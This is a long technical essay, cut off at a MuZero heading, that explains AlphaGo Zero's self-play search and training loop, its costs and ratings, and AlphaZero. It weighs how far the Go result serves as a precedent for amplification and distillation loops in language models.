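# AlphaGo Zero self-play as a precedent for language-model amplification and distillation loops

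## The amplification and distillation loop

An amplification and distillation loop is a method of training an AI system on its own improved output. During amplification, the system uses extra computation on a problem to reach a better answer than it could have given at once. Distillation then trains the system to give the better answer without the extra computation. The two steps repeat, with each round starting from the system trained in the last one.

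The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 went from random moves to superhuman play at Go within days. Researchers have since built similar loops for language models, and several writers on the future of AI treat the Go result as a proof of concept for them. Whether they are right depends on how the loop works and on how much of AlphaGo Zero's success came from conditions that hold in Go but seldom elsewhere.

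### Policy, value and tree search

A program like AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numbers adjusted during training, to make two estimates. The policy gives each legal move a probability, with higher probabilities for moves that look better. The value is the estimated chance that the player to move will win. A network that picks moves directly from its policy, without looking ahead, is called a raw network.

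Looking ahead means following a tree of moves and replies. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, said in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview (*Eric Jang*) that a Go board has 361 points and a game can last 250 to 300 moves, so no computer could explore every branch.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores a small part of the game tree, choosing which part as it goes. On each pass, the program moves down the tree from the current position, preferring moves that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds the position and the network estimates its value. The program then uses that value to update the average for every move on the path. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 such passes per move (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). By the end, the moves that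 did best have received most of the visits. Each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new policy, which is usually much stronger than the network's original one.

Training needs no human games because the positions to search come from self-play, in which copies of the same network play both sides. Training can also use the result of each finished game to correct the value estimates.

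### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) published the general algorithm in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, some months before AlphaGo Zero appeared, and named it expert iteration. Their blog post, *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, explains it through a chess player who studies at home. The player works through a position slowly and discovers which moves succeed. When a similar position comes up in a blitz game, the good move comes to mind at once. Better intuition then makes the next study session more productive, because the player spends less time on poor moves.

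In the algorithm, the slow player is the "expert", a tree search with a network steering it. The fast player is the "apprentice", the network alone. The expert searches many positions and records its preferred moves. Training fits the apprentice to those records, and the improved apprentice then steers the next round of searches. In the Hex experiments the steering worked through one extra term in the score by which the search picks its next move:

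UCT(s, a) + w · π(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

Here UCT(s, a) is the ordinary search score of move a in position s, π(a | s) is the probability the apprentice gives that move, n(s, a) is the number of times the search has visited it, and w is a weight the designers set by trial and error. An unvisited move gets the apprentice's full bonus. After 99 visits, the bonus is a hundredth of its original size, and the choice of move depends mainly on UCT(s, a).

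Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, give a compact formula for the training half. In each round, training minimises

the sum over searched positions of [policy mismatch + λ · value mismatch]

The policy mismatch measures how far the apprentice's probabilities are from the expert's, and the value mismatch measures the same gap for the estimated chance of winning. Setting λ to zero trains only the policy.

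The network matters because it generalises from searched positions to new ones, whereas each search result applies only to the position searched. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this division of labour as "a cycle of mutual improvement". It classes the method as a form of policy iteration, an older family of algorithms that alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it, except that search improves the policy by looking several moves ahead instead of one.

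Anthony, Tian and Barber tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect a pair of opposite edges. Their program started from the rules alone. On a 9×9 board, it won 75% of games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, and it was still improving with training. It also learned considerably faster than a network that trained on self-play without search. The blog post suggests this is because plain self-play rewards a move for beating one opponent, the network's current copy, while tree search tests a move against many possible replies. Because a 9×9 board is small, the Hex result alone would not have shown that the method could master a game as large as Go.

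### Why the loop stops

Anthony, Tian and Barber explain that the pace of expert iteration depends on two quantities. The performance gap between apprentice and expert limits how much the apprentice can gain in a round, and the accuracy of its imitation determines how much of that gain it achieves. Progress stops if the expert is no better than the apprentice or if the apprentice can no longer learn from it.

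Suppose a network starts with a score of 10 on a test scored from 0 to 100. Search can never raise a player's score above 90, and in each round it closes half the distance between the network's score and that limit. Training then raises the network's own score by four-fifths of the improvement from search.

| Round (invented figures) | Network alone, before | Network with search | Network alone, after training |
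|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 42 |
| 2 | 42 | 66 | 61.2 |
| 3 | 61.2 | 75.6 | 72.7 |
| 4 | 72.7 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| 10 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.5 |

The first round adds 32 points and the tenth adds about a third of a point. By then search barely improves on the network's own play, so a bigger network would not help; only a better search would. Suppose instead that the network is too small to hold more than 70 points' worth of skill. It gets stuck in round three, because search still raises its play to 80 each round but training fails to transfer the gain to the network. A bigger network would fix this.

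In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the first kind of stop, in which the program converges towards a fixed point of its improvement step, a policy that further search leaves unchanged. AlphaGo Zero still had a wide gap between the raw network, which Silver and colleagues rated at 3,055 Elo, and the full program with search, which they rated at 5,185. A 400-point lead on this scale means an expected score of about 10 to 1. However, the full program had more thinking time per move in the tournament used for these ratings than in training.

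A fixed point need not be perfect play. The same network proposes the moves and evaluates the positions, so an error in both can survive any number of rounds. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves the policy only while the value estimates are accurate enough. Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the players in self-play habitually resign early, the training data will lack finished games and the network will lose the ability to evaluate late positions. The search then passes those bad evaluations up the tree and may recommend worse moves than the raw network would have chosen. One remedy is to forbid resignation in a tenth of the games.

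### What takes the place of search in a reasoning model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model with further training that leads it to write a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace plays much the same role as tree search does in Go. Within it the model can try an approach, run into a contradiction, go back and try another, in ordinary text and without an explicit tree. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made this method widely known. Charts reproduced in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, show that o1's accuracy on a difficult mathematics contest rose with the amount of computation used in training and the amount used on each question. A developer can amplify further by sampling many traces and keeping the best.

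Jang argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that MCTS is a poor fit for language models because counting visits to each option would give little information. AlphaGo's search uses these counts to choose which moves to explore, but a language model will almost never produce the same line of thought twice. Jang did not rule out a return to some form of forward search.

Here too, developers can distill directly by collecting traces that led to correct answers and training the next model to reproduce them, or to reach the answers with less writing. The other common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and training makes the successful traces more likely. In RLVR, the many attempts and the checker serve as the amplification, and the training serves as the distillation. This matches AlphaGo Zero only loosely, because the model still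 writes traces after training. It has learned to reason better, but may not have learned to answer without the reasoning.

A model also learns much less from each attempt with RLVR than with MCTS. Jang asked listeners to imagine two equal Go players who play a hundred games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games, and the extra win comes from a single improved move. Training on the winner's moves mixes that one useful example with thousands that teach nothing, whereas MCTS would have supplied a better target at every move. A language model that receives one verdict at the end of a long trace has much the same problem as the player learning from wins alone. Enough attempts can make up for this inefficiency.

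Distillation can also happen once, without a loop. Molfetta and colleagues trained search programs on board games, froze them, and turned their search records into written reasoning for a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The researchers did not use the improved model to strengthen the search programs, so the process ended after one round.

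### What Go supplies to the loop

Amplification and distillation matter for takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because they can be repeated. Human research is limited by how quickly people can think of ideas, gather data and complete experiments. A loop that needs only computation avoids those delays, and more chips can make it run faster. According to Forethought's essay, repeated amplification and distillation "may have the potential to lead to explosive growth in capabilities". For that to happen, the loop would have to run unattended outside games. Three features of Go made this easy, and another domain may have each of them fully, partly or not at all.

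A perfect simulator is a program that gives the exact result of any action using negligible computation. The rules of Go provide one, and tree search depends heavily on it because each imagined move must lead to the same position as the real move would. A simulator that is exact but slow, or fast but approximate, partly meets the standard. The feature is absent when the only way to learn what an action does is to take it, as in a negotiation between two companies.

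An automatic win signal is a verdict that takes almost no effort to produce and that only real success can satisfy. Human Go players end a game by agreeing who holds which territory, so programs get such a signal by using the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the game by counting. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* noted that somebody wins a game of Go even when both sides play badly, which ties the estimates to real results from the start of training. Software tests only partly meet this standard, because a faulty program can pass them, and approval from a person or another model does not meet it.

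Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists "low noise" among the properties of tasks that are easy to verify, meaning that the verdict closely follows the solution's quality. It also lists a continuous reward, which ranks many solutions from better to worse. Go offers only a win or a loss, but averaging over many games yields a graded score. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), asked for an environment that is resettable, efficient and rewardable, which covers much of what Go's simulator and win signal provide.

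Neither list requires a bounded domain, meaning one with fixed rules, a fixed list of possible actions and a definite end. Go is bounded. A task with strict rules but an endless choice of steps is partly bounded, and running a company is not bounded at all. Boundedness makes search manageable, but it also limits how good the result can be, because no loop can improve on the best possible way of playing Go. An open-ended domain may have a much higher limit, or none.

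The fourth thing to watch is whether the learner has an opponent or a supply of tasks whose difficulty rises with its ability. Self-play provides this automatically, because a copy of the network is always an equal match. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, explained the benefit in terms of information. A pass-or-fail result carries the most information, one bit, when the learner succeeds half the time. The average falls to about 0.08 bits when the success rate is 1% or 99%. A model therefore learns little from a fixed set of mathematics problems while nearly all of them are too hard, and little again once it has mastered them, unless someone or something keeps writing harder ones.

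## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go from the rules alone

DeepMind's earlier Go programs all learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and used no human games. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, as Silver and colleagues reported in October 2017.

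The programs also differ in how they used search. AlphaGo Fan used search in matches but not to train its policy. AlphaGo Lee had a partial training loop, in which its value network learned from the results of fast games played by the full program, and DeepMind repeated that step several times. In AlphaGo Zero, tree search chose every move in the training games, and the policy learned directly from the move probabilities the search produced.

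### One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero uses a single network to produce both the policy and the value, whereas AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee used a separate network for each. The network's input is a stack of 17 grids, each 19 by 19. Eight grids mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, eight do the same for the opponent, and the last shows whose turn it is. The history is necessary because Go forbids certain repetitions, and the current position alone doesn't show which moves would be repetitions. Earlier versions also received hand-designed features of the position.

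The input passes through 20 or 40 residual blocks, groups of layers that each add a correction to what they receive. The network then splits into two short branches. The policy branch gives 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value branch gives a number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). A value of 0 means an even game, and 0.3 means a 65% chance of winning.

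### How the search picks a branch

Each of the 1,600 passes starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At every position s on the way, the program takes the move a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the passes through the move so far. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move when the position first entered the tree. N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves available from s, and c sets how strongly the search explores. DeepMind chose the search settings with an automatic tuning procedure and did not publish c.

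This resembles the rule that Anthony, Tian and Barber used for Hex, but adds a square root in the numerator. The square root makes a neglected move's bonus grow as the search goes on, so the program eventually returns to moves that the network rated poorly.

As the program carries a new position's value back up the path, it reverses the sign at each level, because a good position for one player is bad for the other. AlphaGo Zero evaluates new positions with the network alone, without random playouts, unless the search reaches the end of the game, where it scores the result by the rules. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee also finished the game from each new position with quick, weak moves and combined the result with the network's estimate.

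After the last pass, the program turns visit counts into probabilities:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / the same quantity summed over all moves

During the first 30 moves of a training game, the temperature τ is 1, and the program picks each move with probability equal to its share of the search visits, which makes the openings varied. After that, τ drops almost to zero, and the program nearly always plays the most-visited move.

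### A position with three legal moves

Suppose a position early in a game has three legal moves, the network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and c is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that every pass through a given move returns the same value. In a real search, these values change as the tree deepens.

| Move (invented figures) | Network's probability | Value found by search | Visits after 100 passes | Score for the next pass | Visits after 1,600 passes | New training target |
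|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1 | 24 | 0.340 | 115 | 7.2% |
| B | 30% | 0.3 | 75 | 0.339 | 1,478 | 92.4% |
| C | 10% | −0.2 | 1 | 0.300 | 7 | 0.4% |

After 100 passes, B has three-quarters of the visits, although the network gave A a higher probability. The next pass still goes to A, because its score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/25, or 0.340, and B's is 0.3 + 0.3 × 10/76, or 0.339. A has a lower average, but it gets a larger bonus for its higher probability and fewer visits. As the visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the averages decide more of the choices. By pass 1,600, B has over 92% of the visits.

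The network learns from the last column. It had recommended A, and training will now push it to recommend B in this position and similar ones. The next search to reach such a position will start with B as its leading candidate and can use its passes to explore what follows B.

### The two targets and the loss function

For every position in a finished game, the program stores the position, the search probabilities π and the winner z. The winner is recorded as +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's numbers, written θ, to reduce a loss:

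(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value v. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search probabilities π. The last, with k set to 0.0001, penalises large network weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

Suppose the network's value for the example position was 0.1 and the player to move eventually won. The value term is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and the policy term is about 1.16. Matching the target exactly would lower the policy term only to 0.29, because the target itself gives some probability to A and C. One training step makes only a small part of this reduction, because each step fits the same network to 2,048 positions at once.

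The winner is a true but noisy training target, because a player can lose from a good position through a mistake a hundred moves later. The noise averages out over many games. The other target, the search probabilities, doesn't depend on who won, so the policy can learn as much from a lost game as from a won one. Jang tested an alternative in the rebuild of AlphaGo discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast. According to *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, study cards for that interview, one version still used search to choose its moves but trained the policy only on moves from games it had won. Its win rate levelled off at about 50% against KataGo, a later open-source Go program.

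### How a new network earned its place

Three processes ran side by side. One generated games, one trained the network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games, and one tested the newly trained network. After every 1,000 training steps, the current network played 400 games against the best network so far, with both using 1,600 search passes per move. It replaced the best network for generating games only if it won more than 55% of the 400.

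*AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* (December 2017), a blog post, explains these figures. If two players are equally strong, each wins an average of 200 games out of 400, with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold of 220 wins is two standard deviations higher, so an equally strong player would pass by luck about once in forty attempts. A 55% score corresponds to a lead of only about 35 Elo points, so the gate accepted small improvements but rejected most apparent improvements that were due to luck.

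Between tests, the best network produced games in batches of 25,000. To vary the games, the program mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. The search could then explore moves to which the network had given a very low probability, and still reject them if they were bad. The program also resigned hopeless games to save computation. DeepMind set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games were winnable, and checked this by disabling resignation in a tenth of games.

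### Getting started from noise

How the loop begins is the least obvious part of the design, because a new network's move probabilities and position values are arbitrary. A search guided by them averages arbitrary numbers, so its results are not yet worth distilling.

*AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* gives a plausible account of what happens next. Under the rules, even random games end with a winner, usually the player with more stones on the board. The value output can learn this crude connection first. Search then starts to favour captures because they lead to positions with higher values, and the policy learns to propose captures. The games become slightly less random, so the value output can learn subtler connections, such as that an area surrounded by one colour belongs to that colour.

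On this account, the value estimate improves before the policy does. Jang described the same order on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He found that about 50,000 random games on a 9×9 board were enough to train a fairly good value estimate, because random play on a small board produces many endings that look like real ones. For a practical project, however, he recommended starting with expert games and removing them later.

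In the games DeepMind published, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones after three hours of training, like a human beginner. At 19 hours, its games showed influence, territory and the basic principles of keeping groups of stones alive. The game at 70 hours was balanced, with several simultaneous battles, and ended in a half-point win. During training, AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for its own variations. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are chases that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

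### Two training runs

DeepMind ran the algorithm twice from scratch, with a network twice as deep the second time.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Duration | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

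In the shorter run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after about 36 hours, whereas DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Lee over several months. At 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero played the 100-game match against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same time limits as in Seoul, two hours per player plus overtime. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

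The 4.9 million games make about 200 batches of 25,000, or one batch every 22 minutes. This pace makes the example attractive to people who write about takeoff. Progress was also smooth, and Silver and colleagues saw none of the oscillation or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect from self-play.

The longer run's program reached 5,185 Elo in DeepMind's final tournament. The shorter run's final rating was around 4,300, according to a message in *Zero performance*, a thread on the Computer-go mailing list. The gain of roughly 900 points took six times as many games and a network that needed about twice the computation for each position. The comparison is rough because the tournament allowed more thinking time.

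Besides supplying the rules, DeepMind tuned the search. It used a network from a preliminary run to tune the search for the shorter run, then used the network from the shorter run to retune it for the longer one. Nobody intervened once a run had started, but the three-day figure covers only a single run, not the earlier work of finding its settings.

### Hardware and cost

The finished AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs in a match, and many reports in 2017 said that was all it needed. Training the network took 64 graphics processors and 19 servers, and generating the games took far more, although the paper doesn't give the number of machines.

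Outsiders used the published figures to estimate how many processors generated the self-play games. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* multiplies five million games by 250 moves and 0.4 seconds per move, which gives about 6,000 days of computation. Finishing in three days would take about 2,000 processors working in parallel. The post says that Aja Huang, one of the program's developers, confirmed the figure. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes 211 moves per game and arrives at 1,595 machines with four TPUs each, or 6,380 TPUs in total. The two estimates differ mainly over whether 0.4 seconds per move refers to one chip or four.

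At $6.50 per TPU per hour, the rental price at the time, the higher count implies a cost of about $3 million for the three-day run and $35 million for the 40-day run. The rental price includes Google's margin, so DeepMind probably paid less for the computing, but these estimates leave out salaries, preliminary runs and failed experiments.

Training this way was impractical for anyone without a data centre. In *Zero performance* (2017), the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto rebuilt the larger network and timed it on a good consumer graphics card. One self-play move took 9.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for AlphaGo Zero. At that speed, the 29 million games would take about 1,700 years.

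Playing, by contrast, now required much less computation. AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 graphics processors. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), shows the power rating of the playing hardware falling from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to a small fraction of that for AlphaGo Zero. Some of the reduction came from better chips, and the rest from distillation and simpler search, which moved computation from the match to training.

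### The program with and without its search

DeepMind rated the finished program in a tournament with five seconds per move. It also entered the raw network.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | 3,055 |

The raw network came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, a program that searched on 176 processors and had beaten a professional. Forty days of distillation had thus trained the network to do much of the work of look-ahead in a single pass. The raw network was probably not superhuman without search, though the two together were. AlphaGo Lee's four wins in five games against Lee Sedol suggest a lead of about 240 points, which would put Lee Sedol near 3,500. Five games are weak evidence, and match conditions differed from those of the tournament, but the estimate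 is well above the raw network's rating of 3,055.

The gap between the searched and unsearched versions is 2,130 points. On the Elo scale, the raw network's expected score against the full program is

1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)) ≈ 0.000005

or about one win in 211,000 games. The methods section of the paper prints this formula with e in place of 10, which would reduce the odds to about 205 to 1. But the paper also says that a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, and that matches a base of 10.

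Nobody has played enough games to check odds of 211,000 to 1, and there are good reasons not to take them literally. Under the Elo system, odds multiply from one pair of players to the next. If one player beats a second at odds of 10 to 1, and the second beats a third at 10 to 1, the first should beat the third at 100 to 1. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proved that this rule can fail even in simple games where the stronger player is always clear. The 2,130-point gap spans several intermediate programs, so small errors of this kind multiply.

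AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 result does little to show how much stronger it was than its opponent. A program favored at 100 to 1 in each game, a lead of 800 Elo points, would win all 100 games 37% of the time. At 1,000 to 1, it would do so 90% of the time.

Sometimes players have no consistent order of strength, as in rock-paper-scissors, the example Andy Jones gives in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) describes such a cycle among three Go programs: an AlphaGo variant that used only a value network, another that used only a policy network, and the older program Zen. The value player beat the policy player in 70% of games, and the policy player beat Zen in all of them, but Zen beat the value player in 60%. Elo, which gives each player a single rating, wrongly made the policy player the favourite against the value player. AlphaGo Zero's raw network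 is also a policy-only player, so its rating could be wrong in the same way.

Self-play adds another bias. Silver and colleagues warned that ratings computed only from games between AlphaGo versions are unrealistically high, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human strength. Jones could avoid the problem in Hex by setting the rating of perfect play to zero. This was possible because a program can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, whereas full-sized Go has no such reference point.

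Elo is more reliable when the gap between ratings is small. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that real games often violate the system's assumptions, but that it still frequently predicts results better than more complicated models when each player has played relatively few games. AlphaGo Zero's rating is 327 points higher than AlphaGo Master's, which implies about 87 wins in 100 games, and it won 89. The 2,130-point gap is best read as evidence that search made an enormous difference, though the exact figure is unreliable.

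### What human games added and limited

To find out what self-play contributed, DeepMind trained a second network with the same architecture to predict human moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. Both networks then played using the same search.

The human-trained player was stronger at first because AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves, while the self-play network from the three-day run predicted 49.0%. The larger self-play network predicted only 51.3% after 40 days of training. The self-play networks played better but predicted human moves less accurately, which suggests that they had moved away from human style rather than simply perfecting it.

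The three-day self-play network was better, however, at predicting who would win the professional games. Its mean squared error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. A sentence in the manuscript's main text says the human-trained network predicted outcomes better, but the results table shows the reverse.

Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who wasn't involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine (*Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*) that a learner who imitates humans can at best become good at imitating them. The experiment supports this for pure imitation, but it doesn't show that human games are a bad place to start. AlphaGo Master started from human data, then trained by the same kind of self-play as AlphaGo Zero, and became far stronger than any human player.

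AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11, but the two programs differ in several ways. Besides starting from human games, AlphaGo Master kept the hand-designed features and random playouts of AlphaGo Lee, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the human start and how much from those older parts. The comparison does show that removing human examples was only a small disadvantage in Go, which Silver and colleagues put at a few more hours of training.

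### How much came from the architecture

AlphaGo Zero changed both the network and the training method, and either could have made it improve faster. DeepMind separated the two effects by training four networks on the same fixed dataset, the last two million games of an AlphaGo Zero run. The networks used either the older convolutional layers or the newer residual ones, and either split policy and value into separate networks or combined them in one. Each then played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move.

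Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at judging positions. Silver and colleagues think that learning both tasks led it to learn a more general representation of the board. It also ran faster, which left time for more search.

Together these large effects come to some 1,200 Elo points, when the whole difference between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446. One figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, because the gains depend on one another and Elo is unreliable over such large differences. All four networks also learned from games that the best design had generated. A weaker network running its own loop would have produced weaker games, and might have fallen further behind with every round. Still, the test complicates Silver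 and Hassabis's statement that the change of algorithm is what made the system much more powerful. The loop also needed a network that could learn what the search found, and image-recognition research had produced one shortly before.

*AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* makes the related point that Go was a lucky choice of game. A Go board is a large, regular grid on which the same local patterns recur everywhere, and convolutional networks handle such input well. DeepMind's list of the domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero includes this match between network and board, as well as the symmetries of Go, which allowed the program to rotate and reflect each position in training. The tree search drew on a decade of research on Go programs. "From the rules alone" fairly describes the training data, but the design also relied on this research and knowledge of the game's structure.

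### Where the three features enter

The search uses a perfect simulator to find the position after each imagined move and the legal replies. With 1,600 passes per move and about 200 moves per game, the 4.9 million games of the shorter run involved around 1.6 trillion passes. If each pass had taken one second in a laboratory, the run would have needed about 50,000 years of laboratory time. An approximate simulator would be fast enough, but its errors would build up with depth, and the search might prefer a move because of a position that could never arise. A program could still play full games without look-ahead and learn from the results, but it would lose the corrected target that the search provides at every move.

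The automatic win signal provides the training target for the value output (z), scores any line of search that reaches the end of a game, and decides the 400-game tests between old and new networks. Without a true result for z, the value output would have to learn from its own estimates or from another fallible judge. Search would then steer towards positions that the judge overrates, and the policy would learn to reach them. If the same judge also decided the test games, they would not reveal the problem.

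AlphaGo Zero's method relies on Go having a limited number of moves and a definite end. Because Go never offers more than 362 choices, the network can give each one a probability in a single step, and 1,600 search passes are enough to concentrate visits on the better ones. With millions of possible actions, the visits would be spread too thinly for the network to copy, which is Jang's objection to using this kind of search for language models. The definite end matters as much. DeepMind stopped any game that reached 722 moves, so every game produced a winner and every stored position received a value target. In a task that never finishes, someone would have to decide when to stop and how to score the result, and the loop would train the network to do well under those rules.

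## AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaStar: the loop with features of Go removed

DeepMind followed AlphaGo Zero with three programs that each worked without something AlphaGo Zero had relied on. AlphaZero had no features specific to Go, and MuZero did not use the game's rules inside its search. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, used no search and could see only part of what its opponent was doing. In January 2026, two researchers at NetEase, a Chinese games company, trained a Go network without any search. Each project changed several things at once, so none is a controlled experiment, but together they narrow down which features the loop needs.

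### AlphaZero: one algorithm for three games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a single algorithm, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero kept the cycle of search and training but dropped much of what DeepMind had fitted to Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each position to get eight training examples from one. Chess doesn't allow this, because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero did without it even in Go. It used the same search settings in all three games, apart from the amount of random noise. It also skipped the 400-game test for new networks and always generated games with the latest one. Because chess and shogi games can end in draws, its value output estimated the average result, with a draw counting as 0, instead of the chance of winning.

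Chess also suits this kind of network less well than Go does. A queen can cross the whole board in one move, and a pawn's options depend on its row. The policy had to cover 4,672 possible moves in chess and 11,259 in shogi, compared with 362 in Go. Chess games that ran too long counted as draws, so an untrained network would have had fewer decisive games to learn from.

DeepMind tested whether the method worked only because Go was a lucky choice of game. The three features of Go that helped most were still present, including exact rules that the search could use.

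Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the fuller results in *Science* in December 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play its training games and 16 newer ones to train the network.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Program overtaken | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, after 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours |
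| Final match | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses against Stockfish | 91.2% wins against Elmo | 61% wins against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were recent world champions among chess and shogi programs. The preprint gave shorter times for Go than the published paper, with 34 hours of training and 8 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee. The two papers also differ in the number of training steps needed to overtake it, so they appear to describe different runs.

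AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will pick its best move and passes a single position's score up the tree. One overrated position can therefore decide the move. MCTS averages over many positions, so the network's errors partly cancel. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues suggested that this is why a neural network succeeded with MCTS after earlier networks paired with alpha-beta search had failed to match the best handcrafted programs.

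*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The preprint reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Each program had one minute per move. Stockfish ran 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of hash memory, where it stores positions it has already evaluated.

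Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess* that the result was "not particularly meaningful". Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making the program recognize when to spend extra time on a critical move, and a fixed minute per move made that work useless. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) included the related point that most human and computer contests give each player a total time for the whole game. Romstad added that the version of Stockfish was a year old, that nobody had properly tested it with so many threads, and that its hash memory was too small for that many. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had the equivalent of a laptop. That was true of AlphaZero's training, but it played the match on one machine with four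 TPUs.

According to the chess site chess24, the complaints implied that Stockfish might have won under fair conditions. For the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues ran a new match of 1,000 games, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess world championship. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it beat the original version when AlphaZero had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

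Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% of games to 84%. AlphaZero still won, contrary to the critics' prediction, but its score, counting a draw as half a win, fell from 64% to 57%. That cuts its Elo lead from about 100 points to about 50. Part of the change may come from AlphaZero itself, since DeepMind may not have used the same trained network in both matches.

The exact margin matters little as evidence about the loop, because Stockfish was already far stronger than any human and AlphaZero had passed it from a random start. Romstad's complaint that the "4 hours of learning" was highly misleading, given the hardware used, matters more. Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 TPU-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. AlphaZero needed so little wall-clock time because DeepMind could play thousands of games at once.

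### MuZero: planning inside a learned model

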